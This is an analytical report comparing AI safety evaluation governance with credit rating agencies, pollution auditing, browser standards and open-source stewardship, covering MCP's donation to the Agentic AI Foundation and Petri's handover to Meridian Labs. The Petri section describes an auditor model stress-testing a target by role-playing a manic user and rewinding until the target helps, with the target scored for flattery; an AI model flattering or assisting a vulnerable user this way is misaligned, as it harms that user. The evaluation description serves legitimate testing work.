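Free patents and good tests haven't reduced Google's lead. Chrome's worldwide share was 64.5% in 2021, according to the CMA, and about 69% in early 2026. TechnologyChecker's *Firefox Market Share Q3 2026* (2026), which uses a different measure, put Chrome at 68.6% and Firefox at 3.65%. On phones, Chrome made about 105 requests for every one from Firefox. Shared standards make it easier to switch browsers, but Google still benefits from having Chrome installed on most Android phones.

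Google's competitors also depend on its money. Google pays Apple billions of dollars a year to be Safari's default search engine. Mozilla's finance chief testified in 2025 that about 85% of Firefox's revenue came from a similar deal. These payments didn't stop either company from opposing Topics, but they could make a longer fight with Google risky, especially for Mozilla.

Competitors restrain one another best when at least one of them would suffer from a bad decision, can detect the problem, and can refuse to go along without losing its customers. In 2018, the four browser makers could reject W3C's version of the DOM because they controlled the software people used. Mozilla and Apple could make their own decisions about Entrust because they kept their own lists of trusted certificate authorities. The most powerful companies all benefited from EME, while researchers and users bore much of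 the risk.

AI safety tests are likely to have the same weakness as EME. A board of competing developers might stop Google from choosing scenarios that favour Gemini, because that would put OpenAI and Anthropic at a disadvantage. But all three companies could benefit from a test that was too easy, and their customers might not notice.

Provenance standards are closer to browser standards, and a public set of sample files, some intact and some altered, could help test whether products follow them, as web-platform-tests does for browsers. C2PA could also require members to promise not to sue researchers who look for security flaws in good faith, which would avoid the mistake W3C made with EME.

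## What do credit rating agencies show about evaluators paid by those they judge?

A company that wants to borrow usually pays a credit rating agency to rate its debt, an arrangement called issuer-pays. The agency's conflict of interest comes from this fee. It doesn't issue the bonds it judges, so unlike Google with its advertising business, it has no product of its own to favour. Some AI evaluators also take money from the developers they test, but bond ratings have a much longer record, and researchers can compare them with what borrowers later did.

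A credit rating is an opinion on how likely a borrower is to repay. S&P and Fitch, two of the three big agencies, rate debt from AAA (the safest) to D (in default). Anything rated BBB− or higher counts as "investment grade". Moody's, the third, uses similar labels.

### Why do borrowers pay for their own ratings?

In 1909, John Moody published a book that graded American railroad bonds. His grades affected prices even though no law required investors to follow them and public information could largely explain them. *The Value of Ratings* (Bernstein, Frydman and Hilt, 2023) found that when Moody graded a bond lower than its market price implied, buyers began to demand a higher return.

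Credit rating agencies charged investors for ratings until the early 1970s. Moody's began charging issuers in 1970, and S&P followed in 1974. *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?* (Becker and Milbourn, 2011) notes that the change coincided with the spread of cheap photocopying. One subscriber could copy a rating for many others, so investors had less reason to pay. When issuers pay, everyone can see the ratings for free. In 2008, S&P charged companies up to 0.0425% of a bond's value, or $212,500 for a $500 million bond.

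Regulation then made ratings hard to avoid. In 1975, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the main US financial regulator, created a category of officially recognised agencies. The amount of capital that banks and insurers had to hold depended on the ratings of their investments, and many pension funds could buy only investment-grade debt. A borrower without a rating from a recognised agency therefore lost many possible buyers for its debt. By 2008, the SEC recognised ten agencies, but three of them still had more than 90% of the market.

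Bernstein and colleagues point out that under these rules, even a rating that contained no information could move prices, because regulated investors would have to respond to it. An AI safety score could gain similar power if a law or a large insurer accepted it as proof of safety.

### How can honest raters produce biased ratings?

An issuer can ask several agencies for a preliminary rating and publish only the best one, a practice called rating shopping. The economists Skreta and Veldkamp showed that this can inflate published ratings even if every agency gives an unbiased opinion.

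Suppose a bond deserves 70 points out of 100, and each rater is honest but imprecise. A rater is equally likely to give a simple bond 69, 70 or 71 points, and a complex one 60, 70 or 80. The issuer publishes the highest score it receives.

| Raters consulted | Average published score, simple bond | Average published score, complex bond |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.0 | 70.0 |
| 2 | 70.4 | 74.4 |
| 3 | 70.7 | 76.7 |

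Ratings shopping does little harm when raters nearly agree, but the harm grows as their ratings diverge. Skreta and Veldkamp use this to explain why ratings became inflated only in the years before the 2008 crisis, although issuers had paid for them since the 1970s. In their account, the debt on sale had become more complex, so raters disagreed more about it. A developer that tests many private versions of a model on Arena benefits from luck in a similar way, but by choosing among models instead of raters.

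*The Credit Ratings Game* (Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro, 2010) adds the possibility that raters lie. Before the crisis, an agency typically received its fee only if the issuer accepted the rating and had it published. An agency that thought a bond was bad had to weigh the fee it could lose by saying so against the damage to its reputation if it gave a good rating and the bond defaulted.

Suppose an agency is 80% sure that a bond is bad, and a quarter of bad bonds default. The chance of default is then 20%. If a default would cost the agency $10 million in future business, falsely rating the bond as good has an expected cost of $2 million, which is more than a $1 million fee. In a boom, perhaps only a tenth of bad bonds default. The expected cost then falls to $800,000, so the agency expects to profit from the false rating.

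Bolton and colleagues also found that a market with two agencies can work worse than one with a single agency. A second rating adds information, but it also gives the issuer another chance to get a flattering one. The damage depends on how many investors take ratings at face value. Experienced investors can allow for inflated ratings, but a pension fund manager whose pay hardly depends on how the investments perform may not bother.

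### Does it matter who pays?

S&P switched from charging investors to charging bond issuers in 1974, which allowed a fairly clean test of whether who pays affects ratings. Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2011), in *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?*, compared S&P's and Moody's ratings of the same corporate bonds, issued between 1971 and 1978. Moody's charged issuers throughout that period. S&P's ratings were lower than Moody's while S&P charged investors, but the difference disappeared after S&P began charging issuers.

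S&P's ratings rose by about a fifth of a rating category on average, which saved a typical issuer about $51,000 a year in interest, or $222,000 in 2010 dollars. The increase occurred only for bonds that probably brought S&P higher fees or whose issuers had more to gain from a better rating. S&P may have received more private information from companies once they were customers, but that should have lowered some ratings and raised others. The fees are the more likely explanation for the increase, although it was modest.

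#### Does competition help?

Becker and Milbourn used Fitch's growth to study competition. In the median industry, Fitch issued fewer than one in ten corporate bond ratings in 1997 and about a third by 2007, but its share grew faster in some industries than in others. They checked whether S&P's and Moody's ratings changed more in industries where Fitch's share had grown more.

Credit ratings became higher and less useful for predicting default as Fitch's market share grew. A typical increase in Fitch's share went with a one-step higher rating for about one company in five. In one version of the analysis, companies rated below investment grade were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as those rated investment grade when Fitch's share was low, but only 2.2 times as likely when it was high.

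Ratings shopping can't easily explain this result, because S&P and Moody's rate almost all US corporate bonds whether or not the issuer pays. Becker and Milbourn think competition reduced the future profits an agency could expect from a good reputation, so the agency had less reason to protect its reputation.

Other researchers dispute this finding because Fitch may have expanded in industries that already differed in ways the data don't record. Bae, Kang and Wang (2015), in *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, tried to control for such differences and found no link between Fitch's share and inflated ratings. Becker and Milbourn themselves cite a study that found ratings of insurance companies improved in quality when a second agency entered the market. The evidence that competition makes ratings worse is therefore disputed, but competition is not a dependable way to fix the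 problems of the issuer-pays model.

### What went wrong before the 2008 crisis?

The worst failures involved collateralised debt obligations (CDOs). A CDO pools many debts, often including mortgage securities, and divides the income into layers called tranches. Losses fall on the lowest tranche first, so the top one can be much safer than the average debt in the pool. An issuer wants the AAA tranche to be as large as possible, because cautious investors will accept a lower return on it.

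*Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?* (Griffin and Tang, 2009) studied 916 CDOs with data from one of the three big agencies. The agency's computer model calculated how much of each CDO could be rated AAA, and its staff could then adjust the result. They adjusted it upwards in 84% of cases. On average, the adjustments added 12.1% of the whole CDO to the AAA tranche.

Adjustments enlarged the AAA tranches of the weakest CDOs the most. In the fifth of CDOs with the smallest AAA tranches under the model, these tranches averaged 42.6% of the CDO before adjustments and 69.4% after. In the strongest fifth, adjustments added almost nothing. Manager experience and insurance against losses, which might have justified a larger AAA tranche, didn't explain the adjustments. CDOs with larger adjustments later suffered worse downgrades.

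Until April 2007, the agency also rated many tranches AAA that met only its own standard for AA, the next grade down. Accounting for both problems, Griffin and Tang concluded that the average AAA tranche had only enough protection for a BBB rating.

These figures don't show why the staff made the adjustments. Griffin, Nickerson and Tang (2013), in *Rating Shopping or Catering?*, looked for the motive by comparing S&P with Moody's. If issuers had merely shopped among honest agencies, tranches rated AAA by both should have been safer than those rated AAA by only one. But among 2,790 CDOs, the tranches rated AAA by both did worse.

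Griffin and colleagues then examined 716 CDOs for which they had both agencies' assumptions. S&P and Moody's often disagreed about the risk of default, yet they typically approved AAA tranches of the same size. When Moody's model allowed an AAA tranche ten percentage points larger than S&P's did, S&P added about seven points to its own result. In the reverse case, Moody's added about 3.5 points. Both agencies seem to have relaxed their standards to match a more lenient competitor.

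Testimony to the US Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission fits this account. Eric Kolchinsky, who had managed CDO ratings at Moody's, said he had been able to refuse only one particularly questionable deal. The banker went to another agency and still got the two AAA ratings he wanted.

The commission's majority concluded in 2011 that the agencies' failures had been essential to the crisis. It blamed pressure from the firms that paid for ratings, but also faulty models, too few staff and weak public oversight. Moody's eventually downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it had rated AAA in 2006.

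#### The agencies' defence

S&P's president, Deven Sharma, told Congress in October 2008 that almost nobody, including homeowners, banks and regulators, had foreseen the collapse. He also pointed out that the SEC had found no evidence that S&P had lowered its standards to please issuers. Griffin and Tang largely accept the second point. The SEC had examined more than two million emails, and the evidence of misconduct was mostly limited to a few embarrassing ones. In the best known, an analyst wrote that a deal "could be structured by cows and we would rate it".

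The defence is only partly convincing. A surprise fall in house prices can explain why the models were wrong, but not why staff so often overrode them in the issuer's favour. Still, most of the people involved may have acted honestly. An analyst who knows that a competitor will approve a deal can easily find reasons to think her own model is too strict.

The Progressive Policy Institute's *Credit Rating Agencies Sending a Clear Signal* (2020) offers a broader defence of issuer-pays. Even among mortgage securities and CDOs, higher-rated debt defaulted less often over the following ten years than lower-rated debt, so the ratings did contain information. But agencies can rank bonds correctly and still rate them all too highly, which matters especially to an investor allowed to buy only AAA debt. An AI test could have the same fault if it correctly ranked five models from safest to most dangerous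 but passed all five.

Charging investors doesn't guarantee honesty either. *Conflict of Interests in Investor-paid Credit Ratings* (Fazeli, 2020) found that Egan-Jones, an agency that investors pay, tended to upgrade bonds with higher returns. Some investors want risky bonds to have good ratings because the rules then let them hold less capital against those bonds. Companies that buy AI systems could have a similar motive if they need a safety certificate more than accurate information.

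### What did the reforms after 2008 leave in place?

In 2008, the three big agencies agreed with Andrew Cuomo, then New York's attorney general, that issuers would pay for a rating in advance, whatever the result, so an agency would no longer lose its fee by giving a low rating. According to Bolton and colleagues, this removes the reason to inflate ratings in their model, but it doesn't stop issuers from shopping for the most favorable one. They recommended that agencies also publish every rating an issuer requests. They warned that an agency with a guaranteed fee may do less careful work unless someone oversees its methods.

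An agency paid in advance also still hopes for repeat business. In a sample the SEC examined, 12 firms arranged 80% of the deals in securities backed by risky mortgages. An agency that offended one of these firms could lose many future fees.

The Dodd-Frank Act, the main US financial reform after the crisis, restricted the other services agencies could sell to the companies they rated and called for more disclosure about requests for ratings. It also required the SEC to study a system in which an outside body would assign agencies to issuers. The SEC published its study in December 2012. A few months later, Griffin and colleagues reported doubts that it would lead to much change. Issuers still choose and pay the agencies that rate them.

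Closer supervision may still have helped. *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality?*, which covers ratings of government debt from 2000 to 2016, found that regulatory pressure weakened agencies' tendency to inflate ratings to win business.

### What happens when the evaluated company can't choose its evaluator?

The best test of a stronger remedy comes from pollution control in India. Factories in Gujarat had to choose and pay private auditors, who measured their pollution three times a year and sent the results to the state regulator. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran a two-year experiment with 473 factories and the regulator's help, described in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

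The old system worked badly. In the factories that kept it, auditors reported that 93% met the limit for particles in smoke, but independent engineers who repeated the measurements found that 59% exceeded it. Factories reported paying about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit, while proper measurements at a typical textile plant cost about 40,000 rupees, so some auditors had probably not taken all the measurements.

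About half the factories, chosen at random, moved to a new system with four parts:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work.
- Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the measurements without warning, usually within a few weeks.
- In the second year, auditors whose results came closer to the engineers' earned more.

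Checking even a fifth of the work can deter repeated falsification. If an auditor falsifies reports at ten factories and each has a 20% chance of being checked, the chance that none is checked is 0.8<sup>10</sup>, or about 11%.

Under the old system, auditors falsely reported 29% of readings as within the limit. The new system cut false reports by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems in the same year, and they reported more honestly under the new one, where their incentives were different.

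Six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower in the factories with the new system. Most of the reduction came from the worst polluters, which faced the heaviest penalties. The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed, so many factories polluted less but still broke the law.

Duflo and colleagues couldn't measure the effect of each part separately because they introduced the first three together. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped, but this comparison wasn't randomized. The parts probably depend on one another. If auditors weren't assigned at random, for instance, one with a reputation for leniency would still attract customers.

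The regulator's power also mattered. In the year before the experiment, the regulator had cut off water or electricity to about a tenth of the factories. An honest AI evaluation may change little if nobody can act on a bad result.

### How are AI evaluators paid?

METR, an AI evaluator, says it has not accepted payment from leading AI developers for running evaluations. It accepts donations from some of their employees, but not from senior decision-makers, and keeps these donations below half its funding. It also competes with AI companies for staff, so its researchers may later want a job at a company they now evaluate.

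Besides its FrontierMath deal with OpenAI, Epoch AI has had contracts to evaluate models for Google DeepMind and xAI and to work on a small pilot test for Anthropic. It says it charges at least as much as industry consultants and uses any profit mainly to support its public research. Before accepting a project, it considers whether it will have full control over what it publishes. Its public list of contracts may omit those worth less than $30,000. Part of its savings is in AI and semiconductor shares, so it has a small financial interest in the industry's success.

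Arena, which sells evaluations to companies it ranks, comes closest to the issuer-pays model. But a developer, unlike a bond issuer, doesn't need to buy anything to be ranked.

Refusing payment doesn't make an evaluator fully independent. Developers give METR free access to their models for evaluations and other research. A developer that disliked a report could give less access next time, or delay it, without having to break a contract or explain why.

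A company has more power over its evaluator when it controls the information the evaluator needs. S&P and Moody's can rate an ordinary company from its published accounts, even if the company objects. They couldn't do this with collateralized debt obligations (CDOs), because an issuer could avoid a rating by withholding information. An evaluator can usually buy access to a publicly available AI model and run its own tests, much as an agency can rate an ordinary company. But the developer of an unreleased model, like the issuer of a CDO, controls access and can turn to a friendlier evaluator.

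AI developers could copy parts of the Gujarat system, and some proposals would pool developers' money to pay evaluators. Random assignment might be difficult because few organisations can test the most advanced models for dangerous abilities, whereas Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the experiment's first year. Repeat checks should be easier, because a second team can rerun a saved test in hours without visiting a factory, if the developer gives it the same access.

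### Where does the comparison with ratings fail?

Borrowers eventually either repay or default, and rating agencies can't control which, so bond ratings can be checked against the outcome. The outcome may not be known for 10 or 20 years, so agencies can rely on a good reputation for a long time, but researchers could count the defaults and show that the ratings had been wrong.

AI safety scores rarely face such a test. Developers replace their models within months, and the public may never hear about a serious failure inside a company. A safe record may only mean that nobody has yet used the model dangerously. Even when an AI system causes harm, the cause may be a customer's software or a missing safeguard that the evaluator never examined.

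There are also too few AI models for reliable statistics. Suppose an agency says that each of 1,000 bonds has a 1% chance of default this year, but the true chance is 2%. Investors would expect ten defaults and see about 20, a large enough gap to raise suspicion if the defaults are independent. Now suppose an evaluator says that each of ten AI models has a 1% chance of causing a disaster this year. The chance of a year without a disaster is 90% if the evaluator is right and 82% if the true risk is 2% per model, so there would probably be no disaster in either case.

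An AI evaluator could therefore be too lenient for years without losing its reputation. Repeat checks can catch an evaluator that misreports its results, as they did in Gujarat. But the Gujarat engineers measured the pollution itself, while a second AI team that reruns the same test will repeat any mistake in the test's design. To catch such mistakes, the second team would need to write some new tests.

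## Do foundations and open specifications remove the owner's power?

A company can answer complaints about its control of a shared tool by giving the tool away, but how much power it loses depends on what it hands over. Anthropic has given away two such tools. In December 2025 it gave the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting AI models to other software, to a new foundation that its competitors also fund. In May 2026 it gave Petri, its behaviour test, to the nonprofit Meridian Labs.

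### What can a donor hand over?

A software project has several parts, and a donor can give away some and keep others:

- Rights in the code matter most when the donor could otherwise change the licence. Anyone can already use open-source code, but its owner may be able to publish the next version on stricter terms.
- The name and trademark tell users which version is the official one.
- The accounts for the code repository and the download service let their holders send an update to every user.
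- The maintainers are the programmers who accept or reject changes. If they still work for the donor, it pays the people who run the project.
- The roadmap is the plan for future versions. A new steward may simply follow the donor's plan if nobody else knows the software well enough to write another.
- Money keeps the project going, and a donor that provides most of it can threaten to stop.

The rights and the name can change hands in a day. Finding and training maintainers who don't work for the donor takes much longer.

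### The Model Context Protocol

MCP is a standard way to connect AI agents to other software, not a safety tool. For example, the maker of a company's accounting software can write one connector, called a server, and any AI assistant that supports MCP can use it to find last month's invoices for an employee.

Anthropic released the Model Context Protocol (MCP) in November 2024. A year later, MCP had 10,000 active servers and its software kits had more than 97 million downloads a month, according to Model Context Protocol (2025). ChatGPT, Gemini and Microsoft Copilot already supported MCP when Anthropic gave it away, just as other companies' products already worked with PDF when Adobe gave it away in 2008.

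#### How the foundation works

Anthropic, OpenAI and the payments company Block co-founded the Agentic AI Foundation as a "directed fund" of the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that hosts open-source projects. A directed fund separates spending decisions from technical ones. The Linux Foundation's *Directed Fund Participation Agreement* for OpenSearch, a search program, shows the usual arrangement. Members pay into a fund and its board decides how to spend the money, while the software project has its own legal entity and rules.

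The Agentic AI Foundation's board sets the budget, recruits members and approves new projects. It doesn't decide how MCP works.

The Agentic AI Foundation charges $350,000 for Platinum membership, ten times the price of a seat on C2PA's steering committee. Only eight companies can be Platinum members, and each gets a seat on the board. The Linux Foundation (2025) named the eight as Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Block, Bloomberg, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Gold members pay $200,000 and elect someone to a shared seat. Silver members that already belong to the Linux Foundation pay between $5,000 and $75,000, depending on their size. Approved nonprofits, universities and government bodies can join free as Associates but cannot vote.

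By February 2026, the foundation had 36 Gold members. At list prices, they would have paid a total of $7.2 million for the one seat they share, while the eight Platinum members would have paid $2.8 million for eight seats. David Nalley of AWS, which is a Platinum member, became the board's chair that month (Agentic AI Foundation, 2026).

Anthropic therefore has at most one vote in nine on how to spend the foundation's money. It has much more influence over the protocol.

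#### Who decides how the protocol changes?

The Model Context Protocol project has eight Core Maintainers, who steer the specification. Two of them are also Lead Maintainers, with the final say. Project posts and foundation announcements from December 2025 to April 2026 give their employers:

| Employer | Lead Maintainers | Other Core Maintainers |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | David Soria Parra, Den Delimarsky | Peter Alexander, Paul Carleton |
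| Amazon | None | Clare Liguori |
| Google | None | Kurtis Van Gent |
| Microsoft | None | Caitie McCaffrey |
| OpenAI | None | Nick Cooper |

The Lead Maintainers can veto any decision, and they appoint and remove the other Core Maintainers. Only the Lead Maintainers can propose a change to the project's governance rules. The change then needs approval from two-thirds of the Core Maintainers (six of the eight) and from LF Projects, the Linux Foundation entity that houses the project.

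The four maintainers from other companies therefore can't remove the veto, or even force a vote on it. If the two Lead Maintainers wanted to change the rules, they could in theory replace anyone who objected. LF Projects could still refuse the change, but it doesn't review ordinary technical decisions.

Maintainers of the Model Context Protocol hold their seats as individuals, so one who left Anthropic for Google would keep the seat. The project's founders chose this rule partly to prevent "capture by any single organization", according to the protocol's governance proposal. But a maintainer who stays at Anthropic still depends on the company for a salary and may own its shares.

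#### What has changed since the donation?

At the time of the donation, the project told users that little would change and the same maintainers would stay in charge. The wider group of maintainers has since become more mixed by employer. Model Context Protocol's *January MCP Core Maintainer Update* (2026) announced that two Core Maintainers were leaving and three were joining, from Anthropic, Microsoft and Google. Liguori joined from Amazon in April.

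Anthropic still holds the top positions in the project. In the same April post, Model Context Protocol (2026) announced Delimarsky's promotion to Lead Maintainer. He was a good technical choice, having co-written the rules for authorising users and led the November 2025 release of the specification. He had also worked at Microsoft before joining Anthropic. But his promotion filled the second Lead position, which the project could have used to share the veto with another company.

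Competitors have still been able to shape the protocol. In January 2026 the project released MCP Apps, an extension that lets a connected program show charts and forms inside a chat. Anthropic and OpenAI developed it together, partly from OpenAI's software. *AAIF's First Quarter Success Story* (Nalley, 2026) credits the move to the foundation with making this possible. That is probably too generous, because the extension appeared only seven weeks after the donation, so some of the work must have started earlier.

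The donation took some powers away from Anthropic. The Linux Foundation holds the trademarks, so Anthropic can't withdraw the name from a competitor. Contributors keep the copyright in their work and license it under Apache 2.0, an open licence, and the project's rules allow exceptions only for other open licences. Anthropic, like anyone else, could still build a closed product from the code, but it couldn't make the official protocol closed. There is no documented case of Anthropic employees using their veto to harm a competitor.

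### Do paid seats buy influence?

Critics of industry foundations object that companies can buy power over standards that everyone else has to follow. The Agentic AI Foundation's early advertising lends some support to this objection. An older version of its members page offered Platinum members "influence over the strategic direction, budget, and approval of new technical projects". The current version instead offers "direct input" on strategy, new projects and policy.

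The Linux Foundation told The Stack that "no single member can steer things unilaterally", because maintainers and steering committees make the technical decisions. This is a good answer for MCP's design. OpenAI paid the same $350,000 as Anthropic but got no veto over the protocol. Anthropic has a veto because it employs the Lead Maintainers, and would have one even if it paid nothing.

The foundation does less to limit Anthropic's power over new projects. A technical committee with one representative from each Platinum member sets the entry requirements and reviews proposals. If a start-up designed a protocol that competes with MCP and asked the foundation to host it, Anthropic would have a representative on the committee reviewing the application, and the start-up would not. The committee records its meetings and lets anyone watch, so outsiders could at least see how Anthropic's representative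 behaved.

Donors also choose what to donate. InfoQ's *OpenAI and Anthropic Donate AGENTS.md and Model Context Protocol* quotes the programmer Simon Willison, who most wanted a shared specification for OpenAI's Chat Completions interface, with tests for compliance. Dozens of slightly incompatible imitations of it already exist. OpenAI instead gave the foundation AGENTS.md, a simple format for instructing coding agents. The gift was useful, but OpenAI still controls an interface that many competitors copy.

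Another critic quoted by InfoQ thought the donation came too early. Linux Foundation projects depend partly on income from conferences, courses and certificates, and the critic doubted that a protocol barely a year old could support them. Membership has held up so far, reaching 190 organisations by May 2026, according to the Linux Foundation's *Agentic AI Foundation Adds 43 New Members* (2026).

The fee structure would be harder to defend for a safety test. Eight companies would have guaranteed board seats, while universities and government institutes that joined for free would have no vote. A charity can pay for Silver membership, as the Future of Life Institute did, but that doesn't come with a board seat either.

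### Petri and Meridian Labs

Petri needs more independence than MCP does because it produces scores for competing companies' models. Its design also involves more judgement. Meridian Labs' *Petri Concepts* explains how three AI models take part in each test, with an example about a user in mental distress:

1. The tester writes a short scenario, called a seed. In the example, the seed describes a user near the start of a manic episode who doesn't realise it.
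2. The *auditor* model plays the user. It also writes the tested model's instructions and invents any software tools the scenario needs. It begins by saying that it has been awake for two days and wants to empty its savings that night and drive to Nevada.
3. The *target*, the model under test, replies. It sees only the conversation, its instructions and the tools. If it uses a tool, the auditor makes up the result.
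4. The auditor continues the conversation or rewinds it. After a rewind, the target has no memory of the abandoned part, but the auditor does. If the target urged the user to get help, the auditor can go back and ask about a spontaneous road trip without mentioning the savings.
5. The *judge* model reads the whole transcript and scores each type of behaviour from 1 to 10, citing particular messages. In the example, the target gets 6 for flattery because it helped once the request sounded milder.

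The judge also scores the quality of the test, including whether the scenario was realistic. A tester should check those scores first, because a badly played scenario can make a safe model look dangerous or a dangerous one look safe.

Anthropic made the original choices about scenarios, behaviours and scoring. Meridian can change them, but it inherited a test that reflected Anthropic's view of what matters. Bloom, which is now part of Petri and is used to study one behaviour in depth, also came from Anthropic.

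#### What did the first releases change?

By 10 May 2026, within days of the handover, Meridian Labs had published Petri 3.0.9. Some changes in the 3.0 series helped models from Anthropic's competitors. Meridian fixed a problem that had made Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and xAI's Grok reject the format in which Petri described its invented tools. A steward that wanted to favour Claude could have left such faults unfixed. These releases came too soon after the handover to show whether Meridian will develop Petri differently from Anthropic in the long term.

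Small technical changes can also affect scores. Judge models sometimes refuse to read disturbing material. Petri used to crash when they did, but it now keeps the transcript and leaves the score blank. Suppose a judge gives 95 transcripts an average score of 2 and refuses to score the five worst, which all deserve a 10. If the tester ignores the blanks, the average is 2.0 instead of 2.4. A steward should therefore publish the number of blanks for each model along with the average.

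#### Who pays for Meridian, and who runs it?

Anthropic didn't mention money, staff or Meridian's board when it announced the handover. A nonprofit has no shareholders, but it can still depend on one donor. If Anthropic paid for most of Meridian's work on Petri, it could influence the test without owning it. There is no public evidence that it does.

Anthropic has since argued, in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), that evaluators shouldn't own shares in a company they evaluate or depend on it financially. The same standard makes sense for Meridian, although it maintains tests rather than using them to judge a particular model. Meridian could show that it meets the standard by disclosing its main donors, its board members' links to AI companies, and the share of Petri's code that Anthropic employees still write.

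Meridian has one important tie outside the AI companies, to the UK government's AISI. Petri runs on Inspect, AISI's framework. PyPI, the service where programmers download Python software, lists Inspect and two Petri add-ons under the account of Meridian's JJ Allaire. Meridian therefore helps distribute a government tool, though other people may also be able to publish updates.

The related Inspect Evals collection shows that nonprofit stewardship can be fragile. Jay, its head of technology and standards, said in a forum comment that AISI hires Arcadia Impact to maintain the collection, yet Arcadia had to ask donors for bridge funding. A missed payment could have stopped work on the tests even though no AI company controlled them.

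### Can users leave and take the code with them?

If a steward abuses its position, users of open-source software can start a fork. Two recent cases, Terraform and Redis, show how well this works when a company changes its licence. Terraform sets up cloud computers from written instructions, and Redis keeps data in memory so that websites can fetch it quickly.

| | Terraform and its fork, OpenTofu | Redis and its fork, Valkey |
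|---|---|---|
| What triggered the fork | In August 2023, HashiCorp barred companies from using new versions in competing products | In March 2024, Redis Ltd restricted companies that sold Redis as an online service |
| Time until the fork was public | 15 days | Eight days |
| Time until the first stable release | Five months | About four weeks |
| Who paid | Smaller companies that sold services for Terraform users, including Spacelift, env0, Scalr and Harness | Large cloud companies, including Amazon, Google and Oracle |
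| What the owner did next | Kept the new licence | Added an open-source licence in May 2025 |

Both owners had a reasonable complaint. They had paid for much of the development, and other companies were selling services based on the software. But those companies had built their businesses on the old licences, which still applied to the old versions. Both forks started from those versions and joined the Linux Foundation. OpenAI could similarly change the licence for future versions of Promptfoo, and its users could fork the earlier ones.

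Valkey moved faster partly because engineers from Amazon and other outside companies had already done much of the work on Redis. HashiCorp's own staff had written most of Terraform, so OpenTofu's backers had to build a new team. They also had to replace Terraform's registry, an online directory of add-ons, because HashiCorp allowed it to be used only with Terraform. The licence that let them copy the program didn't cover HashiCorp's online service.

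Nobody knows exactly how many users moved, because people can install open-source software without telling anyone. Percona, which sells support for Valkey, found in 2024 that about three-quarters of the Redis users it surveyed were at least considering a move. That figure measures interest more than switching, and Percona had a commercial reason to publish it. Amazon made switching easier by offering Valkey on its cloud service for at least 20% less than Redis.

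OpenTofu won some large users, including the investment firm Fidelity, but Terraform remained valuable. IBM agreed to buy HashiCorp for $6.4 billion eight months after the fork began. A fork can therefore give dissatisfied users a good alternative without doing much harm to the original owner.

#### Who would pay to fork a safety test?

OpenTofu's backers promised to pay for more than a dozen full-time engineers for at least five years. At $200,000 a year each, 12 engineers would cost $12 million over five years. The companies could justify the expense because they would have lost business without the software.

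Many users of safety tests are researchers, charities and government institutes, which don't earn money from them. If Inspect Evals struggled to find $50,000, its users would probably struggle to pay for a fork. Another AI developer could easily pay for one, but it would have its own conflict of interest.

Forking a test can also make new scores impossible to compare with old ones. A website can switch from Redis to Valkey and keep working as before, but if a fork of Petri changes the scenarios or the judge, the new steward would need to run older models through the new version to compare them with newer ones. It couldn't do this for models that their developers had already withdrawn.

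### What can't a fork copy?

An open licence covers only what the steward has published. For some safety tools, that leaves out the part that users need most.

| System | What a fork could copy | What it couldn't copy | What users would need to replace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Petri | The code, the built-in scenarios and the scoring instructions | The maintainers' experience and the trust that Petri's name has earned | A team of maintainers, and comparable scores for older models |
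| C2PA | The specification, the open-source software and the names on the trust list | The trademarks, and other companies' acceptance of a new list | Agreements with the makers of cameras and checking software |
| SynthID for images | The general method that Google has described | Google's trained detector and any secret keys | A new watermark and detector, which couldn't read the old marks |
| A private benchmark, such as FrontierMath | The public examples and any open testing software | The hidden questions and answers | New questions, and experts to write and check them |

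Users can leave Petri more easily than the other three, which limits the harm that Meridian or a future owner could do. They already had this protection before the move to Meridian, because Anthropic released the code in 2025. The move added a separate decision-maker.

C2PA's trust list is public, so anyone could fork it and add a camera maker that C2PA had refused. But the company would gain little unless newspapers and social media sites installed the new list. A large photo agency could help by adopting it first.

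Other companies can copy a watermarking method without gaining access to anyone's detector, as Anthropic did with Google's method for text. A company that stopped using SynthID would still need Google's help to check images it had already watermarked.

A copy of a private benchmark would be of little use without the questions. Publishing them would let others run the test, but developers could then train on them. A steward could instead give a second organisation a confidential copy, with permission to use it if the steward closed the test or broke agreed rules. The second organisation would also need the right to run the questions on every company's models. Under the original FrontierMath contract, Epoch AI would have needed OpenAI's permission for such an arrangement.

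Incident records need a similar plan. Anyone can copy public entries from the AI Incident Database, but a new steward can't simply take reports that engineers filed in confidence. The engineers may have trusted one organisation with evidence that could get them fired. When engineers file a report, the steward could ask whether a named successor may receive it. Asking later may be impossible if the steward has deleted their names to protect them.

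## Can balanced boards, public bodies and law do better?

A foundation can own a tool while employees of the affected companies still write its rules. The same problem arose with boilers and electrical equipment long before AI, and some standards bodies responded by limiting how many votes any one group can hold. Governments can go further and run the tests themselves, or pass laws about who may evaluate AI and on what terms.

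### How do balance rules limit an industry's votes?

The American National Standards Institute (ANSI) accredits the organisations that write many US standards, and it expects their committees to balance competing interests. Each committee sorts its voters into interest categories, usually at least producers, users and a general-interest group that can include academics and officials. Under ANSI's traditional benchmark, no category should hold more than a third of the seats on a committee for a safety standard, or a majority on a committee for any other standard.

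Suppose a committee in charge of an AI safety test has 12 members: four from developers, four from organisations that use AI, and four from universities and charities. If everyone votes and changes require a two-thirds majority, a change needs eight votes. The developers would need four outside votes to pass a change they wanted, but only one to block a change they opposed. C2PA's 75% rule likewise makes blocking a change much easier than passing one.

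The limits also "are not hard-and-fast requirements". ANSI has confirmed that it requires outreach to achieve balance but treats balance itself as a goal. Its reviewers can use the numerical limits as benchmarks and ask for evidence of outreach. In practice, a strict limit could let a few empty seats hold up an urgent safety standard, because a large company can assign an employee to a committee for years, while a charity may have nobody to send.

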